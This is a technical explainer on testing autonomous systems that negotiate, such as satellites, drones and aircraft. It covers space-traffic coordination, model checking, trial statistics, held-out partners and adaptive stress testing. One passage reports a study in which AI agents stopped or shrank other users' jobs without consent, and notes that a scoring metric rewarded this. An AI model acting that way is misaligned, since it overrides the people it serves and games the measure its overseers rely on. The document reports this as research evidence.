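# Verifying and validating autonomous systems that negotiate with humans and other platforms in safety-critical missions

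## Machines that negotiate during a mission

Verifying and validating a negotiating system means checking that a machine acts safely when it agrees its next move with other machines or people. Two aircraft, satellites, ships, road vehicles or robots may need the same stretch of air, orbit, water or ground, and one has to give way. Often a human controller decides, or the parties follow a rule set in advance. Both arrangements become harder to maintain as vehicles multiply, revise their plans within minutes and belong to owners who answer to no common authority. Engineers then let the machines negotiate with each other, and need grounds for trusting the result.

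Negotiation here means an exchange of proposals and replies through which parties that make their own decisions agree on a joint course of action. A party is any human or machine in the exchange, and a partner is any party other than the system under test. Broadcasting one's position can prevent a collision, but it is not negotiation, because it calls for no reply and leaves the receiver free to do anything. For example, SpaceX publishes the predicted paths of its Starlink internet satellites every hour, a practice that *Stargaze*, the company's 2026 description of its tracking system, compares to airliners broadcasting their location and flight plan. Obeying a command is not negotiation either. An air traffic controller who orders a climb expects compliance, but a pilot who replies with a different altitude has begun to negotiate.

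An exchange can be very simple and still count as negotiation. Around the start of October 2025, China's space agency emailed NASA about a possible collision in orbit: "We would like to recommend you hold still and we'll do the maneuver." SpaceNews' *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* quotes NASA official Alvin Drew as saying this was the first time that had ever happened. The email proposed who should do what, and NASA could have declined.

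Negotiation is easier when all the machines have the same owner. When one of the four small satellites in NASA's Starling mission detects a spike in the plasma around the Earth, the satellites can radio one another and, according to NASA, work out a joint observation plan. One owner wrote the rules for all four and wants the same thing from each. The difficulties begin when a machine must negotiate with one that runs another party's software and serves that party's purposes.

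### The stages of a negotiation

Suppose software had handled the whole exchange between China and NASA. China's side would begin by requesting that NASA's side hold still while China's moved. NASA's side might return a counter-proposal, saying that it can hold still until 6 p.m. but must fire its thrusters after that. There may be several counter-proposals or none. A party accepts by agreeing to the latest terms without changes; a reply that changes any of them is another counter-proposal.

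Acceptance creates commitments, which are what each party must or must not do under the agreement. In this case, one satellite must move and the other must stay on its course, because the first satellite's calculation depends on that. During execution, thrusters fire and the paths separate. When the two satellites have passed each other, release ends the commitments and both operators may plan freely again.

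A negotiation can also break down at any point. A partner may refuse, a thruster may fail after acceptance, a party may withdraw, or a lost message may leave only one side with a record of the agreement. Each party therefore needs a safe default for when no agreement is reached or an agreement fails. A satellite's default might be to stay on its published path or to dodge independently.

The protocol is the set of rules for which messages each party may send, in what order and with what effect. Many agreements made under one protocol differ only in names, times and places, so engineers can write their common form once as an agreement pattern (a working label, not an established term) and check it before anyone uses it.

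### Starling 1.5

NASA launched its Starling satellites in July 2023 into an orbit close to part of the Starlink constellation, and software plans the manoeuvres on both sides. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a design paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, engineers from NASA, SpaceX and a contractor, explains how two satellites trying to avoid each other could steer into each other. A Starlink satellite recomputes its path about every ten minutes and typically carries out a manoeuvre within about five hours of settling on it. The US military unit that checks planned paths for close approaches does so every eight hours, and Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, say that 16 hours must be allowed in case a plan misses one round. Either fleet could therefore finish a manoeuvre before the other received the plan for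 it.

NASA and SpaceX already had a standing agreement for their other satellites. SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA publishes every planned manoeuvre at least 24 hours ahead and then sticks to it. This works because one side is willing to commit to its plans in advance. Hejduk and colleagues judged the situation "simply not resolvable" with the existing tools when two fleets both change their plans at short notice.

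NASA and SpaceX designed a faster screening service, which SpaceX then built. When an operator submits a satellite's predicted path, the service compares it with the latest paths of all the other participants and warns both operators of any close approach. The target is to send the warning less than a minute after submission. Operators can submit a path as a trial, as a plan to adopt if the check finds no problem, or as a firm intention. Each worrying approach gets an entry on a shared board, which lists each operator's position as none, claimed or refused.

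An operator that makes a claim must soon submit a new path that removes the danger and creates no new one above its own risk limit. The other operator should keep its satellite on course until closest approach, or accept that it may have to make its own manoeuvre. An operator may refuse for practical rather than hostile reasons, such as having no working thruster or receiving the warning too late to plan a response.

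When a Starlink satellite and another operator's spacecraft are predicted to pass too close, SpaceX usually moves its satellite. In NASA's Starling 1.5 experiment, Starling moved instead. According to NASA, the Starling side used the screening service to accept responsibility for manoeuvring, and Starling then autonomously planned and executed a manoeuvre that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. In its account, NASA does not specify whether software or a person accepted that responsibility.

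NASA's accounts describe one such manoeuvre, which was probably never urgent. On a mission page revised in March 2026, NASA calls the event "a conjunction simulation test", a qualification missing from its earlier account. Hejduk and colleagues had also planned to lower the alert threshold far below the collision risk at which operators normally act, to have people watch with kill switches, and to handle any serious approach manually. The experiment is good evidence that the chain from warning to claim to manoeuvre can work between two fleets whose owners built it together, but weak evidence that it would work in a real emergency or with a partner who had no part in the design.

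The operators also had almost nothing to bargain over. The service's warning took the place of a request, and the board had no option for a counter-proposal, such as sharing the manoeuvre or moving today in return for a favour next week. The two sides could settle who would move, but the mover alone chose how. Operators who wanted to discuss more had to do it elsewhere, while the entry still read "none".

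The designers deliberately kept the system minimal. They rejected a central service that would assign the duty to move, because operators would have had to disclose private details of their fleets and countries with their own rules were unlikely to submit to one authority. They also considered accepting only paths that screening found free of conflicts. Under that rule, the duty to move would often have fallen on whichever operator sent the next update, and an operator could have avoided it by updating less often. Voluntary claims avoid the problems of both alternatives and leave a record that licensing agencies can audit, but they do not make the outcome fair. Hejduk and colleagues concede that if one operator must commit 24 hours ahead and the other only 12, the second can wait for the first to move.

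### Whether such coordination has become routine

Fast screening has spread since the experiment, but negotiation between machines has not, at least in orbit. SpaceX now runs a screening platform that is free to participating operators, and its *Space Safety Platform Documentation* gives typical response times of under a minute. In January 2026, SpaceX reported more than a dozen operators in the closed trial and planned to offer them wider tracking data that spring.

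SpaceX (2026) reported to the US communications regulator in July that Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. In that period SpaceX coordinated with other operators "hundreds of times", and in most of those cases its own satellites moved. When another fleet's satellites pass through Starlink's orbits, the two operators usually divide responsibility for avoiding a collision by time. The visitor is responsible early on, and SpaceX takes over close to the encounter. Outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times.

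These figures suggest why one side makes most of the moves. SpaceX acts when the chance of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry norm is 1 in 10,000. An operator with such a low threshold will often want to move long before its partner sees a reason to talk. The figures do not show exactly how often the two sides negotiate, because a standing agreement means they do not have to contact each other every time.

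Many potential negotiating partners do not communicate at all. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that, by SpaceX's count, Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths. Key findings from an operators' meeting, published by the space surveillance conference AMOS (2026), describe an attempt to set up manoeuvre coordination by emailing roughly 60 operators, of which eight responded. In late 2025, a satellite whose operator did not share its flight path manoeuvred five hours before it was due to pass a Starlink satellite, cutting the expected distance from about 9,000 metres to about 60. SpaceX detected the change and planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour, and the collision risk went back to zero without either side proposing anything to the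 other.

For operators who do want to talk, SpaceX provides a phone line that its staff answer around the clock and an email address that pages the people on duty.

Governments and other companies are building more of these systems. Hejduk and colleagues hoped that Starling 1.5 would shape the US government's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), TraCSS had 94 pilot organisations in December 2026, with more than 15,635 satellites between them, and its stated purpose is to provide basic tracking data and safety services. In August it was still in pilot mode because of uncertainty over its budget (Jewett, 2026, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*). Satcat's commercial protocol, *Rules of the Road*, uses rules based on how well each satellite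 can manoeuvre to decide which one must move, and lets operators signal their intentions or override the assignment.

The European Space Agency has gone furthest towards actual negotiation. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes a prototype that may support negotiation between operators and could refer their disputes to a mediator. Gugeanu's *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the component for this could evaluate the manoeuvres operators propose and run a negotiation or mediation procedure where needed. The developers were still refining it through pilot use and shadow operations, in which a system works through real cases without steering any satellite.

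### Four terms for checking

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. The specification for the Starling service included the one-minute limit, so engineers can verify that part by submitting many paths and timing the warnings.

Validation checks whether the specification and the system serve their purpose in the real setting. A screening service could answer within a minute every time and still do little to prevent collisions if half the operators in the area never submit a path. Finding this problem requires checking which operators are active there and how they behave, not just timing the warnings.

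Formal methods are mathematical techniques that prove or refute a property of a model of the system. For example, a model might assume that the claiming satellite always stays at least one kilometre from the other satellite's published path, and that the other satellite follows that path exactly. It follows that the two never come within a kilometre of each other, whatever their orbits. No number of test flights could establish this for every pair of orbits. But the proof applies only to the model, so if a thruster misfires on either satellite, an assumption fails and the separation is no longer guaranteed.

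Model checking is one of these methods. A program explores every state that a model can reach and either finds a violation of a stated property or shows that there is none. In a simplified Starling board, for example, two operators each start at "none" and may switch to "claimed" or "refused", which gives nine combinations. The property to check is that at least one operator has claimed by the time the satellites meet. The program would report a violation, since nobody has claimed in four of the nine combinations, and list the steps that lead to it, such as the first operator refusing and then the second. The designers of the real board knew that an operator might refuse or stay silent, and relied on the other to see this and move. Whether the other can always do so is a separate property, and checking it would need a model that also includes time, fuel and working thrusters.

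### A search-and-rescue example

In an invented mission, a survey drone working in a search area needs to cross a 2 km corridor used by a crewed rescue helicopter. The drone must request permission to cross. A human coordinator may veto the crossing beforehand or revoke permission after giving it. Another drone flying nearby belongs to a second operator and runs that operator's software. The survey drone is the system under test, and its partners are the helicopter crew, the coordinator and the other drone.

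The mission has four constraints, which are conditions that must hold regardless of what the parties agree to.

1. Only one aircraft may be in the corridor at a time.
2. The survey drone must land with at least 20% of its battery charge.
3. The coordinator must be able to revoke permission at any time.
4. Every request must either receive an answer or lapse to a safe default.

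## Why negotiated behaviour is hard to test

Engineers can check the battery rule in the search-and-rescue mission largely by testing the survey drone alone. They fly it in different winds and see whether it lands with 20% of its charge left. The corridor rule is harder to test because it depends on what all the parties do, and the tester controls only one of them. The survey drone can keep every agreement it made and still end up sharing the corridor with a helicopter that came back early.

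### Partners outside the tester's control

The second operator may keep the other drone's software secret and can update it the night before a mission. The survey drone's tester can ask for a copy, build an imitation, or test against the version currently in use. None of these guarantees that the other drone will behave the same way in service.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats this as a problem of interoperability, which it defines as the ability to act together, not just exchange information. Testers have to examine compatibility and teaming between systems that different developers built independently (section 4.2.13). The Department warns that this gets harder when data arrive late, or when a system often changes tasks and its teammates must respond. Both are ordinary events in a negotiation. The section lists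 methods that can help, such as combining live and simulated tests, but doesn't specify how many partners or software versions a system must be tested with before approval.

A National Academies committee that studied military command systems saw several cases in which units had chosen different releases of the same system. Functions that only one release supported could make it harder for the units to work together.

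During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and another boat hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix the software. Two rival companies had built the boats, and a third supplied control software for some of the vessels. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The accident is evidence about mixing suppliers' software rather than about negotiation, since nothing in the report suggests that the boats were negotiating.

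### How many trials would be enough

Suppose five types of platform may meet in service, and each may run any of four software versions. That makes 20 different negotiators. Each can meet any of the others or another copy of itself, which gives 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 possible pairs. Meetings of three give 20 × 21 × 22 / 6 = 1,540 possible combinations.

The tester next works out how many trials each pair needs. If a negotiation between the pair fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record could be luck, so the tester finds the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

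In statistics, the rule of three is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule is common in medicine. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that stops monitoring the hearts of low-risk patients and sees no harm in the first 100. The true risk could still be as high as 3%.

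Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure for one pair of negotiators, 6.3 million for all 210 pairs and 46.2 million for all the triples. That confidence applies to each pair separately. To be 95% confident about all 210 pairs at once, the tester needs about 83,000 trials of each, or 17.5 million in total, again without a failure.

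Running this many trials is feasible in simulation, though it takes a lot of computing time, but nobody could fly that many real encounters. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2025) took about 71 seconds to generate, run and assess one traffic scenario. At that speed, 6.3 million trials would keep one computer busy for 14 years, or a hundred computers for less than two months. Testing would also have to resume whenever software is updated, since one additional version on one platform creates 21 new pairs and requires 630,000 more trials.

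For a tester who cares only about the average failure rate across all encounters, 30,000 trials in total are enough, provided that each pair turns up as often as it would in service. But if all 210 pairs are equally common, each gets about 143 trials, and seeing no failures in those trials shows only that the pair fails less than about 2% of the time. The tester also has to know how often each pair will meet in service. A 2018 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, warned that testers of autonomous systems will probably not know such frequencies, even when there is no adversary (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*).

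The rule of three has other limits. It slightly overstates the bound on the failure rate for small samples. Ten trials without a failure give a bound of 30%, while the exact calculation gives 26%. The rule no longer applies after a single failure, when the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. It also assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a test detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

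### Partners that react and adapt

The derivation multiplied 1 − *p* by itself *n* times, which is valid only if the trials are independent and *p* stays the same. A partner that learns can break both conditions. Suppose the other drone learns that the survey drone gives up its slot after two refusals. It then refuses twice every time, and the tester collects thousands of repetitions of one tactic. That tactic may be safe between these two drones, but the tests don't cover the other ways the exchange could go.

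Wiping the partner's memory before each trial makes the trials independent again. But the tester then learns only how the two drones behave when they first meet, whereas in service they may have met every day for a month. Testers cannot wipe a human partner's memory, and people's behaviour also varies from day to day.

Trials can depend on each other even when nobody learns. Suppose the tester runs 30,000 trials as 300 sessions of 100, and the partner keeps the same settings throughout each session. In the worst case, all 100 trials in a session succeed or fail together, so the tester really has 300 results, and the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Trials with copies of one machine can be dependent too. Sparrow and colleagues expect machines with the same design and training to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. A tester who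 uses a thousand identical drones also learns little about how a different model would behave.

Partners also react within a single encounter, so recordings and scripts are poor substitutes for them. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car safely avoids a vehicle following a script. When a second self-driving car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same start and destination, the two cars collide because each keeps responding to the other. Similarly, if the survey drone asks for 10:05 instead of 10:00, a recorded negotiation still supplies the reply to 10:00.

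### The number of possible dialogues

Suppose the survey drone can request any of five crossing times at any of four altitudes, which makes 20 possible proposals. The partner can accept, refuse or counter with one of the same 20, and the drone then has the same choices. This gives 20 × 2 = 40 dialogues that end at the first reply. Each further reply multiplies the number by 20, so 800 dialogues end at the second reply, 16,000 at the third and 6.4 million at the fifth. If each of those five replies can also arrive either promptly or late, the last figure rises to about 205 million.

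Many of these dialogues differ in ways that hardly matter, but it is hard to tell which differences matter. This complicates the natural approach of grouping similar dialogues and trying a few from each group. For example, a partner that accepts a crossing at 10:00 and at 10:10 may still refuse 10:05 because of a conflict in its schedule that the tester cannot see.

Conditions outside the dialogue also vary. The coverage section (4.2.12) of the Department of Defense's guidebook lists weather, terrain, bystanders, adversaries and teammates among the conditions that a test may have to vary. There may be no teammates or many, with different roles and different needs for communication and cooperation. The Department estimates that a system could easily face "billions to trillions of combinations". It shows no calculation, but the figure is plausible, since 30 yes-or-no factors give about a billion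 combinations and 40 give about a trillion.

The guidebook distinguishes the realism of each test from the number of tests. Repeating a test under the same conditions shows how much the system's behaviour varies under those conditions, but little about how it behaves under others. The Department also warns that testing only in ideal conditions leads people to overestimate what a system can do.

Sparrow and colleagues call the growth in combinations a state-space explosion, and it also affects mathematical proofs about such systems. They count the possible inputs, the contents of the machine's memory, the mission and the available actions, and conclude that nobody could test even a representative sample. Standard statistical methods test selected points and estimate what happens between them, but Sparrow and colleagues argue that autonomous systems respond too irregularly for this to guarantee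 adequate coverage. They expect the number of states to grow even faster when machines share decisions with people. Computers have become much faster since 2018, but if each reply multiplies the number of dialogues by 20, a machine a thousand times faster can test dialogues only two or three replies longer.

### Systems that pass alone and fail together

At an intersection, one self-driving car is going straight and another is turning left. Each stops to let the other pass, and neither moves again. Stopping for another car would count as a success in most tests of a single vehicle, but here it causes a deadlock. Cheng and colleagues produced deadlocks in simulation with two driving systems, Roach and OpenCDA, even though OpenCDA's cars can exchange messages to cooperate.

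A deadlock may need three parties. The survey drone might wait for the helicopter to cross, while the helicopter waits for the other drone to leave and the other drone waits for the survey drone to clear its exit. If any one of them is absent, the other two can proceed. Tests of all 210 pairs could therefore pass and still miss this failure, which is why the 1,540 triples are counted.

According to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), research on components that work separately but clash when combined goes back at least to 1995. The proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) covers a case in which a forbidden result requires two capabilities at once. In the rescue mission, one machine might be able to reserve the corridor without the coordinator's consent but be unable to fly there, while another can fly there but cannot make a reservation. Together they could make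 an unauthorised crossing that neither could make alone. The proof shows that approving components separately cannot guarantee that the combination is safe, but it does not estimate how often real combinations fail.

Some evidence about frequency comes from software agents doing office work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents built on five leading AI models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. It used requests that a model could handle individually, and compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. When the users shared a computing budget, a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%.

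Larger teams also behaved differently from small ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents in teams of four did something during the task, compared with 25% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Still, a tester who had seen only teams of four would have had little reason to expect most agents in a team of sixteen to do nothing.

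### No single correct outcome

A tester needs a standard of correctness, called an oracle, to decide whether a system has passed a test. The mission constraints provide part of one. For example, two aircraft in the corridor at once is a failure whatever the parties agreed. But a survey drone could satisfy the constraints by never asking to cross and landing with plenty of charge, even if it found nobody. If the drone gives way to the helicopter and arrives ten minutes late, no constraint determines whether that was a good agreement. That may depend on whether the helicopter was carrying a casualty or someone was waiting to be found on the far side.

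The Department of Defense reports that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that engineers can more easily obtain the expected results for a component's normal behaviour than for its behaviour outside normal conditions. This matters for negotiation because a tester would want to know what should happen after one breaks down halfway.

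In *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Josh Wallin describes a hypothetical case in which two attack drones from different makers approach the same target. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming has cut off their operators and their batteries are running low. The drones can still share their assessments, but that does not settle which one is right. They might rely on the surveillance drone that first reported the target, or call off the attack because there is any doubt. Wallin does not say which outcome is best, and a tester could not define the expected result until a commander had chosen between such policies. He uses the case to argue that groups of autonomous systems bring risks that tests of a single system may not reveal.

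Even a deadlock is hard to recognise automatically. Cheng and colleagues' program counts one car as waiting for another if the first has stood still for about five seconds and their predicted paths conflict. If a chain of waiting cars leads back to the first car, the program reports a deadlock. People who reviewed recordings of the reported deadlocks confirmed 68% of them for Roach and 40% for OpenCDA.

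Errors of this size can change a study's conclusions. The program reported an average of 65 deadlocks per run for Roach and 123 for OpenCDA, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that Roach was better at cooperating. Human reviewers confirmed nearly equal numbers, about 46 for Roach and 48 for OpenCDA.

The same behaviour can also pass one reasonable standard and fail another. In the shared-budget scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A tester who measured the total value of the finished work would have rewarded the behaviour, but the users whose jobs were stopped would probably have called it a failure.

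### How far standards and fewer choices help

Engineers could arguably avoid much of this difficulty by allowing fewer than 20 different proposals and having manufacturers share a protocol. A commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks cites USB as a model, because a common standard for data and power lets devices from many manufacturers work together. If a standard did the same for negotiation, testers could check each of the 20 negotiators against the standard instead of against every possible partner, which would cut the number of trials from 6.3 million to 600,000.

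Restricting the choices helps even more. With three possible proposals instead of 20, and at most five replies, the number of complete dialogues falls from about 6.7 million to 726, all of which a computer can run. The simplified Starling board goes further, with only nine combinations. Sparrow and colleagues accept that ordinary testing works for systems that make simple decisions from a few inputs, such as anti-lock brakes.

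Testing against a standard can replace testing in pairs only if the standard covers everything that affects the outcome. A message standard does not, because two drones can follow it and still exchange correctly formatted refusals until their batteries run out. CNAS therefore recommends adding behavioural standards to the technical ones. Like the procedures that human operators learn, these would cover matters such as how machines keep out of each other's way in a shared space. Human crews can improvise when a procedure does not fit, but CNAS (2025) pointed out when it released the report that autonomous systems cannot rely on informal coordination. Their makers have to program the coordination in advance, even when they are competitors.

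Paliskara and colleagues found something similar in a simulated clinic, where each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment. All the agents could see a shared calendar and patient notes. For four of the five models, teams that could also message each other did no better than teams that could not. Instructions about behaviour made a large difference. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from another caller, and book before ending the call. The other environments needed different instructions, though.

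A behavioural standard can also supply part of the missing oracle. If the rule is that a drone gives way to a crewed aircraft, a drone that does not give way has failed. Restricting the messages makes negotiation less flexible, because a drone limited to three crossing times cannot propose a fourth that would suit everyone better. It also does not reduce the variation in the weather, the aircraft or the partner's decisions. The tester can run all 726 dialogues and find that each leads to a safe agreement or a safe default, but the second operator's drone could follow the protocol exactly and still enter the corridor a minute before its agreed time.

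## Test methods that search for failed agreements

Before trials begin, testers need to decide how to score each kind of failure, because counting only successes would not show which kind occurred. One drone might make a safe agreement about when to enter a corridor and then enter a minute early, while another might never get a reply. Engineers would fix these two problems differently.

### Four ways for a negotiation to fail

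One workable scheme asks four questions about each trial, in order, and stops at the first "no".

1. Did the parties agree? If their logs do not show the same terms, the trial is a failure to agree.
2. Did they agree in time? If too little time remained to carry out the terms, it is a late agreement.
3. Would the terms meet every mission constraint if everyone kept them? If not, it is an unsafe agreement.
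4. Did everyone keep the terms? If not, it is a broken agreement.

In the search-and-rescue mission, an agreement made at 9:59 for a 10:00 crossing is too late if the drone needs two minutes to reach the corridor. An agreement to take a long detour is unsafe if the drone would land with 15% of its charge. The coordinator may revoke permission at any time, so a crossing agreement that ends this way does not count as broken if the drone obeys.

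Suppose two versions of the survey drone's software each succeed in 900 of 1,000 trials.

| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 900 | 900 |
| Failure to agree | 80 | 10 |
| Late agreement | 15 | 10 |
| Unsafe agreement | 1 | 30 |
| Broken agreement | 4 | 50 |

When version A fails, it is mostly because it doesn't get permission and waits outside the corridor, which causes a delay. Version B nearly always gets an agreement, but 80 of its 980 timely agreements (8%) are unsafe or broken, compared with 5 of 905 (0.6%) for version A. A helicopter crew would much rather meet version A, but the success rate gives no reason to choose between them because it is 90% for both.

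Testers should also record whether each trial violated a constraint. A drone that enters the corridor early may find it empty, and a drone that fails to reach an agreement may still cause a collision if its safe default does not work.

### Testing with unfamiliar partners

In held-out partner testing, developers build a system using one set of partners, and testers try it with others they have kept back. New partners are needed because machines that practise together develop habits that outsiders do not share. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on each other's hints. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that software trained with copies of itself has averaged 24.61 points out of 25. Such software often does badly with new teammates, who don't know its conventions.

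The tester first collects candidate partners that behave differently from one another. *PopGen* (2026) uses partners with simple, hand-written habits. In its hunting game, one partner chases only rabbits and another chases only stags, which it cannot catch alone. Partners can also be trained with machine learning. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a method that saves copies of a partner from the start, middle and end of its training to get a mix of beginners and experts. For the survey drone, useful partners might include one that refuses twice before accepting, one that always replies just before the deadline, and one that accepts a slot and then leaves the corridor late.

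The tester then selects a varied subset and runs the system with each partner in each role. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) used 12 partners, chosen from 24 candidates in one game and 60 in another. Each partner played five episodes from each of two starting positions, for a total of 120 episodes. Swapping roles matters in negotiation too, because a drone that is good at making requests may be bad at answering them.

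A score means little without something to compare it with. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) compares results with partners from the same training run, from other runs of the same method, and from different methods. A large drop from the first to the last suggests that the system has learned its training partners' habits rather than how to cooperate. Because some partners are hard for any system to work with, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AT-Drone*, also trained drones specifically for each set of test partners to estimate the best result that could be expected.

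In their experiments, teams of drones chased other drones around obstacles. In one arena, drones trained with the researchers' method had a collision rate of about 50% when their partners always chased the nearest target, and 25% when their partners had learned to chase by practising with each other. With a mixture of all the partners, the rate was 32%. Reporting only the mixed figure would hide the twofold difference between these two kinds of partner.

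Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, tested teams of three drones chasing two that were twice as fast. With unfamiliar teammates, their method succeeded in 82% of runs, with a collision rate of 13.67%. When the obstacles were also in unfamiliar places, success fell to 44% and the collision rate rose to 54.67%, even though these arenas had fewer obstacles than the training arenas. If no run with a collision counted as a success, nearly all of the 56% of runs that failed were crashes rather than timeouts. The method also worked on real drones and four-legged robots. But the robots exchanged no messages, so the results are about coordinated movement rather than negotiation.

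Held-out partners are no longer a useful test once developers can tune a system to them. Dizdarević and colleagues keep theirs on a server, and research teams must register an experiment in advance to get 1,000 scored games. The second operator in the rescue mission could similarly let the tester exchange messages with its drone's negotiating software without seeing the code.

A pass is evidence that the system works, at the measured rate, with partners like those in the test set. That rate is a fair estimate for service in similar conditions if the tester drew the partners at random from the partner population. If the tester picked them by hand, the pass shows only that the system can handle those partners' habits. The set may also be less varied than it looks. The Hanabi partners imitate players from a single website who all use the same family of conventions, although Dizdarević and colleagues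 argue that these conventions leave room for many styles of play. Some researchers use real people instead. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) used 119 participants.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Dangerous failures may be so rare that ordinary trials never produce one. Adaptive stress testing uses an optimiser to look for them in simulation. The optimiser controls whatever the tester allows it to change, such as the delay before a reply, the error in a position reading or a partner's next move. It looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. A list of all possible failures would not be much use, because almost any system will fail if another vehicle swerves into it at the last moment.

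*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold when another aircraft gets too close. Two aircraft with the system must not both go the same way. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other picks a compatible manoeuvre (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). This is simpler than negotiation because the second aircraft cannot make a counter-proposal, but the two systems still have to settle on compatible manoeuvres within seconds.

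The tester needs the software under test, a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability model of the disturbances. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled copy of the ACAS X software, and the optimiser had no access to its internals. They defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model built from US radar records supplied the starting positions and the probability of each manoeuvre.

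The simulation advances one second at a time, with a new disturbance at each step. The optimiser scores each complete run as follows:

score = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ + final reward

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the disturbances (or probability densities, when the disturbances vary continuously). The final reward is a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure. Otherwise it is minus the closest distance between the aircraft, so the optimiser can learn from runs that nearly failed. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely failure gets the best score. The optimiser tries many runs, and more often tries those whose opening disturbances have scored well.

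For example, suppose the survey drone can collide with the helicopter in two ways. In the first, a reply arrives four seconds late (probability 0.05) and a gust then pushes the drone sideways (probability 0.1). The combined probability is 0.005, which gives a score of −5.3 before the bonus. In the second, the helicopter suddenly turns towards the drone (probability 0.0001), which gives a score of −9.2. The optimiser would report the first collision, and the tester can replay that run exactly to look for the cause.

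Lee and colleagues searched for near-collisions between two aircraft from 100 starting positions, using 2,000 simulated runs for each position, and found them from 18 positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per position, they found near-collisions from 25 out of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

Some of the three-aircraft failures came from the coordination messages. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level and the others climb or descend around it. In these runs, however, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and got the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found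 it without being directed to it. A test with only two aircraft could not have found it.

The 18 in 100 figure measures how often the search succeeded, not how often ACAS X fails. In nearly six million simulated encounters without such a search, a later prototype had a near-collision about once in 5,700 encounters. Lee and colleagues note that the 82 two-aircraft starts where the search found no failure may have had none to find, or the optimiser may have missed it.

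The optimiser could vary only the manoeuvres that pilots made on their own initiative. The simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed the system's instructions after a fixed delay, so the results provide no evidence about faulty sensors or disobedient pilots. The model's probabilities can also be wrong. In some failures, an aircraft suddenly climbed or descended towards another. Lee and colleagues considered this even rarer than their model implied, partly because the model left out the early warnings that real pilots receive.

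If a search finds no failures, the tester can claim only that this optimiser found none with this computing budget and these permitted disturbances. That is useful evidence, particularly if the same search has found faults in earlier versions, but it does not give a failure rate or guarantee safety.

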